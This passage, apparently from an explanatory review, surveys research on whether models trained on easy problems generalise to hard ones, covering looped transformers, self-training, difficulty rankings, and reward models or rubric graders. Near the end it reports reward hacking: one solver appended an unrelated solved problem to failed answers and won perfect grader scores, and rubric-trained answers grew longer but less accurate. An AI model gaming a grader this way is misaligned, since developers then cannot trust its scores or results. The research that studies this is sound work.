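### Looped language models

The recurrent networks trained on 32-bit parity problems and solved 512-bit ones, while ordinary transformers failed on inputs five symbols longer than those in training. A fixed stack of layers limits the number of steps a transformer can perform, so researchers have built transformers that loop through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that these models outperform ordinary transformers on longer parity, addition and copying problems, with the number of loops matched to the difficulty of each problem.

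*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest recent result on this kind of reasoning. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must combine two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. An ordinary transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers, which it has already passed by the time it works out the first. A looped model runs through those layers again, so it can then retrieve the second fact.

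Kohli and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts, some of which never appeared in training examples that combined two facts. Ordinary transformers never learned to combine those facts, even with as many layers as the looped models had in total, counting repeats. Looped models memorised the training set after 100 passes through the data and learned to combine the held-out facts after about 10,000. Running extra loops also let them follow longer chains of facts than any in training, until further loops began to make their answers worse (overthinking).

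Larger language models have gained less. Ouro-1.4B, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, gets worse at grade-school mathematics problems when it runs for too many loops. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues trained it with varying numbers of loops and a penalty that pushes its internal state towards a stable fixed point. After eight loops, its accuracy fell 8.26% from its best, compared with 20.47% for the original model, and its best accuracy rose by 4.01%. The problems were no harder than before, so this is evidence that the model can tolerate extra loops, but not that it can use them to solve harder problems. In *UpLoop* (2026), the average score of a converted language model trained with at most three loops rose from 58.07 to 58.55 when it ran for four.

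Even on simple tasks, whether a network solves larger problems can depend on the training run. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped models could add binary numbers much longer than those they were trained on, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer.

### Training on the model's own answers

Instead of changing the network, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, advanced the difficulty in small steps. They relied on the fact that a model trained on 16-digit sums can often do 17-digit ones. For addition with the last digit first, the procedure was:

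1. Train a small transformer on 2 million correctly labelled sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Have it answer 50,000 sums that are one digit longer.
3. Train it further on the original sums and its own answers, drawing half the examples from the newest set.
4. Add another digit and repeat.

The model reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit problems without being given any more correct labels. The same method extended string copying from 10 symbols to over 120.

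On harder tasks, this failed without a filter. Wrong answers tended to be too short, because the model dropped digits or steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With that filter, the model went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 70-digit numbers, written in the normal digit order, with over 98% accuracy. For multiplication, they also trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four models gave the same one. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers kept this way were correct. Models that started with products of two five-digit numbers and used both filters reached near-perfect accuracy on products of two nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds. In mazes, filtering by agreement among three models extended the paths they could solve from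 9 steps to 30, and worked about as well as using a program to check each path.

When filtering fails, errors build up in what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Wrong answers at one length lower accuracy at the next, which puts more wrong answers into the following round, until the model fails altogether. They added mistakes deliberately to find out how much error causes this. Dropped digits and digits off by one, the kinds of mistake the model made itself, did more harm than random numbers. The model also became less likely to correct an answer it had once got wrong, because it kept training on the wrong answer. It could still improve on longer sums if there were few wrong answers in its training data, and it tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after five.

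Agreement between models is a strong filter for wrong answers in multiplication, because two models that are both wrong will rarely produce the same long number. It is a weaker filter on yes/no questions, where all the wrong models give the same answer. If five models were each right 60% of the time, independently, only about 79% of the answers on which at least four agreed would be correct. If the models shared a bias, such as judging code by its tidy comments, filtering by agreement could make the selected labels worse.

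### Beyond puzzles

The company could try the same approach, training on programs of one page, then two, then four. Lee and colleagues found that the steps can't be too large, because a model produces bad labels when it attempts problems too far beyond its training. In their fastest runs, they set the steps by checking accuracy against the true answers, which the company couldn't do. Length is also a poor measure of how hard a program is to judge, because a short program can contain a subtle fault and a long one can be repetitive. The method also requires the model to have some success just beyond its training range, and models doing multiplication without written steps had too little.

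Puzzles also have one exact rule, which all the original labels follow. A network can learn a shortcut instead, but the experimenter can usually find examples that expose it, as Zhou and colleagues did with long carries. When the labels come from people's own judgement, people may be unable to label the examples that would show whether a network has learned the truth or learned to imitate their judgement.

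Most of these networks also started with random parameters, so they had to learn the whole rule from the small problems. A base model has already learned from text that includes difficult material, so easy examples may only have to elicit abilities it already has. When Lee and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with pretrained language models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, both reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the small transformer, and the larger of the two did better.

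## Do language models trained on easy questions answer hard ones?

If easy examples only have to elicit what a base model already knows, a few school questions with answers might be enough to get good answers to college questions. Two studies tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hase and colleagues found that easy training questions worked almost as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues found that training helped mainly on questions about as difficult as the training questions, and sometimes made answers to other questions worse.

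### Training on school questions

Hase and colleagues used four collections of questions with known answers. ARC has US school science questions for grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, from which they took high-school and college questions in mathematics, science and computing. GSM8K has school mathematics word problems, and StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

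Most of their results are for Llama-2-70b, a base model that Meta released in 2023. Their simplest method was to put eight or ten questions with answers in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They also trained a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations, and fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. They used only 160 examples to train the probe and for QLoRA, because hard questions were scarce and most were needed for testing.

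Easy examples in the prompt closed 70–100% of the gap in performance on hard questions between models given no examples and models given hard examples. Model size made little difference on MMLU, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

| Easy questions in the prompt | Hard questions in the test | Number of test questions | Gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grades 3–5 | ARC, grade 8 | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
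| MMLU, high school | MMLU, college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K, 2–3 steps | GSM8K, 6–11 steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA, 1–2 facts | StrategyQA, 4–5 facts | 427 | 72% ± 93 |

Only the ARC figure is precise. The other intervals are so wide that easy questions may have recovered less than half of the gap, and the interval for StrategyQA includes zero. They are wide partly because the gap was small. On MMLU questions of both levels, Llama-2-70b got 48% right with no examples and 57% with ten. On 603 questions, chance alone can move a score by about four percentage points either way.

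The gap was much bigger on GSM8K, where eight worked solutions in the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 5% to 56%. Eight solutions can't have taught it arithmetic, so they might only have shown it how to lay out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this possibility on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivially simple questions in the same format as the real ones. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so the format can't have been all that mattered.

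Labels for hard questions also tend to cost more and contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 to 320 questions, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard ones more often than not. In another experiment, they mislabelled a share of the easy MMLU training questions and twice that share of the hard ones. Training on easy questions worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Those error rates are plausible given the estimates they cite, that experts get about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions.

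The company may therefore do better with reliable marks on short programs than with unreliable marks on long ones. But the mistakes in this experiment were simulated, and real reviewers' mistakes are more likely to be consistent.

### Ranking questions by which models get them right

Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare questions and students. In its simplest form, each student has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

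P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here the "students" are language models. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance for difficulty 1, and a 12% chance for difficulty 3. For a stronger model, with ability 3, the chances are 98%, 88% and 50%. Nobody observes the abilities or difficulties directly, so a program searches for the values that best explain which questions each model got right.

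This version ignores guessing. On a question with four choices, even a hopeless model should be right a quarter of the time. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used a version with a guessing term c:

P(right answer) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Setting c to 0.25 raises the weaker model's chance of answering the hardest question correctly from 12% to 34%. Kordi and colleagues tried adding guessing terms, but these sometimes gave easy questions high difficulty scores, so they kept the simpler formula.

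The records came from a public leaderboard and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. Because each of those models had answered the whole dataset, the difficulty ranking should be close to the order given by counting how many models got each question right. A random quarter of the models produced almost exactly the same ranking, and newer models not used in the ranking also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

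Kordi and colleagues then divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. Besides ARC and GSM8K, they used MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and two reasoning tests called BBH and MuSR. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

The gains were mostly in the bins nearest the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the sixth bin onwards. In bins far from the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below the same model's accuracy before training. Training on the hardest BBH questions also made models worse at easy ones. The most encouraging results were on GSM8K, where Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but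 Llama models showed no gain on most bins.

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is hard | Mostly people | Thousands of models |
| Levels of difficulty | Two or three | Ten |
| Starting models | Mostly base models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Models already tuned to follow instructions, 1 to 14 billion |
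| Training | A few examples in a prompt, or light training on 160 | Full fine-tuning on about 75 to 1,200 questions |
| Comparison | The untrained model and a model trained on hard questions | The untrained model only |

### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi and colleagues suspect that human ratings of difficulty explain much of the disagreement. If many questions that people call hard are easy for a model, its correct answers to them are weak evidence that it can generalise from easy questions to hard ones.

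Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty ranking with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. Neither measure worked on every dataset. The number of steps had almost no relation to difficulty in MATH (−0.08), and in MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier. The correlations may be weak partly because the study used only the hardest of MATH's five levels, so the questions varied less.

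Ding and colleagues found much closer agreement. For each pair of questions, they asked five people which was harder and compared the majority view with a ranking based on models' answers. The two agreed on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common sense. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing two questions directly is probably a better measure of difficulty than the grade a question was written for, although many participants said they couldn't easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs. But Kordi and colleagues point out that Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgement, so some of this agreement comes from the method.

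The human ratings can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, accuracy did fall as questions got harder by nearly every human measure they tried, so the ratings meant something for the model too. They also sorted questions by a measure taken from models, based on how much probability four smaller models gave to the right answer. Easy questions still recovered most of the gap. (Questions that are hard for a model with 7 billion parameters may of course be fairly easy for one with 70 billion.)

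Which measure of difficulty matters depends on what someone wants to know. For the company, the hard programs are the ones its reviewers can't mark reliably, and some of those will be easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues' results are a warning about programs at the edge of the model's ability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built each hard question out of an easy one instead of relying on ratings. The easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Anyone who can reliably answer the hard question can answer the easy one, and models mostly can too, but not always. When GPT-4 Turbo, the best model they tested, answered the harder question correctly, it had about a 92% chance of answering the easier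 one correctly, averaged over mathematics, code and following instructions.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard ones. They measured consistency, meaning how reliably the model solved the easy problem in a pair when it could solve the hard one. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems and was highest at 80%. This result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who measured accuracy on the hard questions themselves, although papers on this subject often cite it as evidence for hard training data.

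### The size of the difficulty gap

In both studies, training on easy questions helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. Hase and colleagues also tried examples from ARC for their college test. The model recovered 74% of the gap with 8th-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with 3rd-grade questions, compared with 97% with high-school questions from MMLU.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The fall from 97% to 74% comes with a change of dataset, so the ARC questions might have helped less because they were a different kind of question. The fall from 74% to 57% doesn't have that problem, but it is tiny in absolute terms. If the gap on college questions was about nine points, as it was on MMLU overall, the fall is about one and a half points, or about nine of the 603 questions.

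Kordi and colleagues have far better evidence of a decline, because they tracked it across ten bins and six datasets. They argue that splitting questions into only two or three groups hides the decline, since many of the easy and hard questions are then close in difficulty. That may well be true of high-school and college questions, but it is harder to believe of 3rd-grade science and college physics, unless grade level is a very poor measure of difficulty for a model. We can't compare that gap with the one between the first and tenth bins, because they have no common scale.

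### The starting model and the training method

Kordi and colleagues used models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, which had probably brought out much of the models' existing ability. A base model whose score rises from 5% to 56% when given eight worked solutions has a lot of unused ability, but a model that already answers in the right way can't make most of that gain. Further training may then add little, and can make the model worse.

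Two details in their results fit this explanation. On ARC, accuracy hardly changed whichever bin they trained on, so hard questions helped as little as easy ones. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model significantly worse, so Kordi and colleagues had to replace them with correct solutions generated by models from the same families. Something about the form of the original solutions must have disrupted what the models could already do, and the same thing could account for some of the losses on distant bins.

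Kordi and colleagues also trained much more heavily. They adjusted every parameter about 750 times for a single bin of MMLU-Pro, while Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs generally made 12 updates, in larger steps but only to the added parameters. Heavier training gives a model more opportunity to specialise in one kind of question.

Other experiments also suggest that the method matters. In Hase and colleagues' study, QLoRA recovered 70–100% of the gap on three of the datasets but did worse on GSM8K. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, another model that already followed instructions, on competition mathematics and GSM8K, and its gains were also concentrated near the difficulty it was trained on. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training models on smaller versions of problems such as planning and testing them on larger ones. Every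 method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the larger problems.

The best explanation of the disagreement seems to be that a few easy examples in a prompt help bring out a base model's abilities without changing them, while heavy fine-tuning on a narrow band of questions changes a model that had few abilities left to bring out. But nobody has varied the starting model and the training method separately. Repeating Kordi and colleagues' ten-bin experiment on a base model, once with examples in the prompt and once with full fine-tuning, would do much to settle the disagreement.

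### Compared with what?

The studies also measured success against different baselines. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right with no training, 48% after training on easy questions, 50% after training on hard ones, and 51% after training on the same number of questions of random difficulty. Hase and colleagues would report that training on easy questions achieved 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of eight points over no training. Ding and colleagues, who used random difficulty as their baseline, would report a loss of three points.

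Kordi and colleagues have no equivalent of the 50% figure, because they used the same bins for training and testing and so couldn't fairly test a model on the bin it had trained on. When easy training doesn't improve a model on the hardest bin, hard training might not have improved it either, as seems to have happened on ARC. Hase and colleagues' measure would be meaningless there, because there would be no gap to recover.

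The choice of baseline can't explain the cases where a model did worse after training than before. If training on hard questions helps at all, those cases would also score below 0% on Hase and colleagues' measure.

### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

Nobody seems to have repeated either study directly on newer models. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning instead, and their results also conflict.

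Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on a tenth of the available problems and varied which tenth they used. Qwen3-4B improved by 34 percentage points when trained on the GSM8K problems it had most often got wrong, but by only 3 when trained on those it had most often got right.

The training method, GRPO, explains much of this. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that score better than the others. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Qwen3-4B's attempts differed in success at only 4% of training steps on the easy problems, compared with 34% on the hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B started out weaker, so it learned something even from its easiest problems, and the two kinds of problem led to similar gains of 37 and 40 points.

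So the easy problems failed with Qwen3-4B largely because hardly any training took place, and the result is little evidence about whether learning on them would carry over to harder problems. Pikus and colleagues also tested the models on a much harder mathematics contest. Only the model trained on the hardest problems beat the original model, by one question out of 15.

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, got the opposite result with the same method on very small models. They trained some on all five levels of MATH and others on only the three easiest. On the hardest level, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% after training on the three easiest levels and 12.5% after training on all five. It scored even lower after training on a random sample from all levels, equal in size to the easy set, so the smaller amount of data didn't explain the result. They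 think small models solve the hardest problems so rarely that the training signal from them is mostly noise. They expect the pattern to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, but didn't test any.

Both results fit the rule that this kind of training works best on problems the model sometimes solves. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) also found that training on medium problems worked as well as training on easy ones, or better. This rule helps with choosing training data, but it concerns what is easy for the model. Following Pikus and colleagues' advice also requires correct answers to the hard problems.

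Whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones seems to depend on what the hard ones require:

- In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks in an online shop. Training on the easy tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Much of what it learned was presumably how to use the shop, which the hard tasks need too.
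- *POPE* (2026) found no meaningful transfer in mathematical reasoning. Mixing easy problems into training on hard ones sped up progress at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than it did after training on those alone.
- In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy questions about charts lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, and training on hard questions raised them.
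- *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that models trained on easy counting problems failed on harder ones, while those trained on a mixture did about equally well at every level.

The shop result is what we would expect from elicitation, since the model mainly had to apply general abilities in an unfamiliar setting. Hard mathematics problems may need an approach that the model rarely or never tries, and rewarding it for solving easy problems doesn't make it try that approach. The company would face the same problem if checking a million-line program requires methods that short programs never require.

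When answers are available at every level of difficulty, training on a mixture is usually the safest choice. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models to match a stronger model's outputs and found that very easy or very hard problems generally led to worse results than a varied set.

### Test questions that the models had already seen

All of these benchmarks are public, so their questions may have been in the models' pretraining data. If a model had memorised the answers to college questions, a few school questions in the prompt might be enough to bring out those answers, which would look like generalisation from easy to hard.

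Hase and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models had already seen some of the test data during training. They found that the base model Qwen-72b appears to have trained on StrategyQA questions along with their written reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a quarter of HumanEval, a popular coding test, was in GPT-4's training data.

Memorised answers are unlikely to account for the whole result. Even with ten examples, Llama-2-70b got only 57% of MMLU questions right, so it can't have memorised most of the answers in a form it could use. But the gap was only nine points, and a few dozen memorised answers among the 603 college questions would be enough to affect how much of the gap the model appeared to recover.

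Leaked questions would distort Kordi and colleagues' results differently. If many of the models on the leaderboard had seen a difficult question and its answer, most of them would get it right, and the ranking would put it in an easy bin. Kordi and colleagues think comparing bins reduces the problem, since leaks would affect relative results less than raw accuracy. Both groups recommend using questions written after the models' training data was collected. Hase and colleagues would also accept questions that have never been public.

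### Hard questions with known answers

Both studies share a limit that new questions would not remove. Marking the tests required correct answers to every hard question, so someone had already been able to answer each one. For example, the right professor can easily answer college science questions that most people find hard. Hase and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to questions where almost no amount of human effort would give reliable labels, such as unsolved problems in science.

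Elicitation is also easier when people already know the answers because, as Burns and colleagues argued, similar text was probably in the training data. If nobody can answer a question, the model would have to work out the answer itself before easy examples could elicit it.

These tests also can't show whether a model has learned to answer truthfully or to answer as a person would, the two rules in Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment about the diamond. On a college exam, a knowledgeable person's answer is nearly always the true one, so a model that had learned to imitate such a person would recover as much of the gap as one that had learned to tell the truth.

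## Can a model trained to grade easy work grade hard work?

The company could use the reviewers' marks on short programs to train a second model, a grader, and have it mark the long programs. The grader could pick the best of several attempts or supply the rewards for further training. This is a reward model applied to harder work than people have marked. It helps only if grading carries over from easy work to hard work better than solving does.

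### Checking and finding

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial can take 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as an example of how much easier checking can be than finding.

Something similar may hold for long mathematical solutions. The solver has to find each useful step among many useless ones, while the grader only has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If hard problems mostly need more steps, or steps that are harder to think of, each step may still be as easy to judge as those in easy solutions. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves the related point that a language model can learn to score right solutions clearly above wrong ones without becoming much more likely to write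 a right one.

However, judging steps one at a time doesn't reveal what is missing. Every line of a program may be correct while the program never checks whether a user has permission to delete a file. People also find it hard to judge a solution when they don't know how to solve the problem. To build *ProcessBench*, a test of graders, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions to competition problems. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Up to five experts checked each solution, but the researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

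### Ranking solutions to harder problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the idea on MATH, a set of competition problems. They gave their models solutions to the problems at levels 1–3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The solvers and graders both started as Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 billion or 34 billion parameters.

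They built three kinds of grader. An outcome grader learned to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer, a process grader learned from labels on each step, and a combined grader learned from both. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad examples, the combined 7-billion-parameter grader judged 79.8% of steps and 74.4% of whole solutions correctly. The process grader was about as accurate on steps but judged only 63.5% of whole solutions correctly.

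To use a grader, they had the solver attempt each problem many times, added up the grader's scores for each final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. One level-5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that the robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The solver mixed up hours and seconds in 139 attempts and answered 36 metres. It gave the right answer, 10 metres, in 99 attempts. A majority vote would have chosen 36 metres, but the grader's scores added up to 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36.

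With this method and 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver scored 52.5% across all difficulty levels. A majority vote over 256 attempts, with a solver also trained only on easy problems, scored 46.0%. The grader's advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, and Sun and colleagues concluded that graders generalise from easy to hard problems better than solvers do.

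The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Majority votes fail more often on hard problems, which leaves a grader more room to help. The re-ranking results all come from graders trained on easy problems, so they don't show how much better a grader trained on every level would have done. The solvers weren't clearly bad at generalising from easy problems to hard ones, either. After fine-tuning on easy solutions, the smaller solver got 12.2% of hard problems right, compared with 9.9% after fine-tuning on all levels. A larger solver trained on better solutions did do worse when fine-tuned only on easy ones, scoring 32.2% against 35.4%, but those figures cover the whole test, not just the hard problems.

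Their programming experiment is closer to the company's problem. They trained a solver and an outcome grader on introductory programming exercises, then had the grader pick one of 16 attempts at each test exercise.

| Exercises (34-billion-parameter models) | At least one of 16 attempts correct | Grader's choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| Interview level | 18.3% | 10.7% |
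| Competition level | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The grader found a correct program in about two-thirds of the introductory exercises that had one, and in well under half of the competition exercises. Correct programs are rarer among attempts at hard exercises, so even a grader that judged easy and hard exercises equally well would have missed more of them. The last row also depends on only a few programs, because there were only 100 competition exercises.

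### Using the grader's scores as rewards

Sun and colleagues also trained solvers with reinforcement learning, using the process grader's scores on hard problems in place of correct answers. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter solver trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% |
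| Then PPO on easy problems, with their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then PPO on all problems, with all the answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| Then PPO on all problems, with the grader and only the easy answers | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The solver trained with the grader did better on hard problems than the one trained with true answers to hard problems. But judging by the scores, the test had only about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven more correct answers. Most of the overall gain came from easy problems, which people could have marked themselves.

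Results were less encouraging with another training method, iterative DPO. A solver trained only on easy problems got 16.0% of the hard ones right. When training also included hard problems, with answers marked by the grader, accuracy fell to 10.7%, below its level before any reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop each run by checking accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels, so they needed the correct answers to hard problems.

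### High accuracy for the wrong reason

A grader can also do well on unfamiliar work without having learned the rule its trainers intended. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for such cases by training graders on one kind of work and testing them on another, in 69 pairings. Given an instruction and two responses, the grader had to choose the one that followed the instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time.

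Many of the results looked very good. LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta, reached 75% on difficult visual puzzles after training on easy ones, and 84% on questions about US history after training on Python programming instructions.

To interpret these figures, Clymer and colleagues compared them with two other accuracies. One was the accuracy the model could reach with training on the new kind of work itself, which they took as a measure of what it was capable of. The other came from a baseline with no fine-tuning, which simply chose the response that the base model found more predictable as text. They then calculated

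elicitation = accuracy after training on the old work / accuracy the model is capable of

differential elicitation = (accuracy after training on the old work − baseline accuracy) / accuracy the model is capable of

For US history, elicitation was 87%, which implies that the model was capable of scoring about 97%. If the baseline had already scored 80%, differential elicitation would be (84 − 80) / 97, or about 4%, and training on Python would account for very little of the 84% score.

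Good responses are often the more predictable ones, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong and few ways to get it right. Clymer and colleagues therefore also wrote test cases in which the obedient response was the less predictable one. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name, without using capitals, an animal that barks, and it adds that a response in capitals would earn $100. Graders trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response in such cases. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and favoured responses that repeated common misconceptions.

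Across all the tests, the trained grader chose the better response 66% of the time on average, but it agreed with the untrained baseline 70% of the time. So it was slightly better at picking the response that resembled internet text than at picking the better one. Larger models did better on work that was merely unfamiliar, but not, on average, on test cases designed to expose a wrong rule.

It's less clear why this happened. If the graders had learned during training that predictable responses were usually right, the effect should have been strongest when the training data most often fit that pattern. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship of this kind. They suggest that a base model more strongly represents features that were common in its original training data, and so picks them up more easily, but they call their evidence for this weak.

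The paper's benchmark consists of 15 of the pairings that standard fine-tuning handled badly, including one from easy programming tasks to hard ones. Standard fine-tuning averaged 4% differential elicitation on the benchmark, where the maximum was about 48%. The best of the seven methods tested, which bases its output on a direction in the model's internal activations, averaged 12%, but was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairings.

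### Training against an imperfect grader

A grader with a low error rate can still reward mostly wrong solutions on hard problems. Suppose it rewards 95% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If a solver makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and half are right, the grader rewards 475 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. If only 20 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems are right, it rewards 19 right solutions and 49 wrong ones. Its error rate is still 5%, but 72% of the solutions it rewards are wrong.

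Training then makes this worse, because it reinforces whatever features the accepted wrong solutions share. The solver produces more solutions with those features, so the 5% error rate, which described the solver's old mistakes, no longer applies. Clymer and colleagues therefore warn that a grader used to train another model has to be reliable in the worst case, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Choosing the highest-scoring solution carries a milder form of the same risk. Sun and colleagues found that this worked less well than adding up scores across many attempts, and thought it might be selecting solutions that the grader overrated.

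*ScalePRM* (2025) describes an extreme case. A solver learned to add an unrelated, solved problem to its failed attempts at mathematics problems, and the grader gave these responses a perfect score of 1.0. Developers can stop this particular trick by restricting the format of responses, but they have to notice it first.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained models against learned reward models. As training continued, quality by a more trustworthy measure rose, peaked and then fell. The reward model's scores are a poor guide to when quality has peaked.

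### Grading with a checklist

Developers now often give the grader a rubric, a checklist written for one question, so that it doesn't have to judge overall quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions with rubric-based grading. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the grading with a panel of three leading models from different companies.

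They tracked the checklist items that the grader had newly started to credit, and measured the share of those credits that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for an item when the answer covered only part of it. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

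The strong grader didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised mistakes or padding. Training had made the answers longer and more complete, but less accurate. The panel was also made up of models and may have had biases, although it agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

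*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical item and make up the lost reward on easier ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a grader may still credit an item after someone deletes the passage that earned it. Withdrawing that credit can be enough to make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have encouraged.

Researchers have tried several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on any single item. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to correct faulty rubrics before training starts. But a person or model that knows what a good answer contains still has to write the rubric. The company could write one much more easily for a page of code than for a million lines.

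### Graders on harder mathematics

The two older studies tested small graders on work that is easy for current models. Many newer graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and researchers have tested them on much harder mathematics. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark covers four sets of problems, from school to olympiad level. Its score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a grader that correctly judges 90% of sound solutions but only 30% of flawed ones scores 45. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists the scores of many graders, including these three.

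| Grader | GSM8K (school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model trained on human step labels for MATH | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a general model given instructions | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| o1-mini, an early reasoning model given instructions | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

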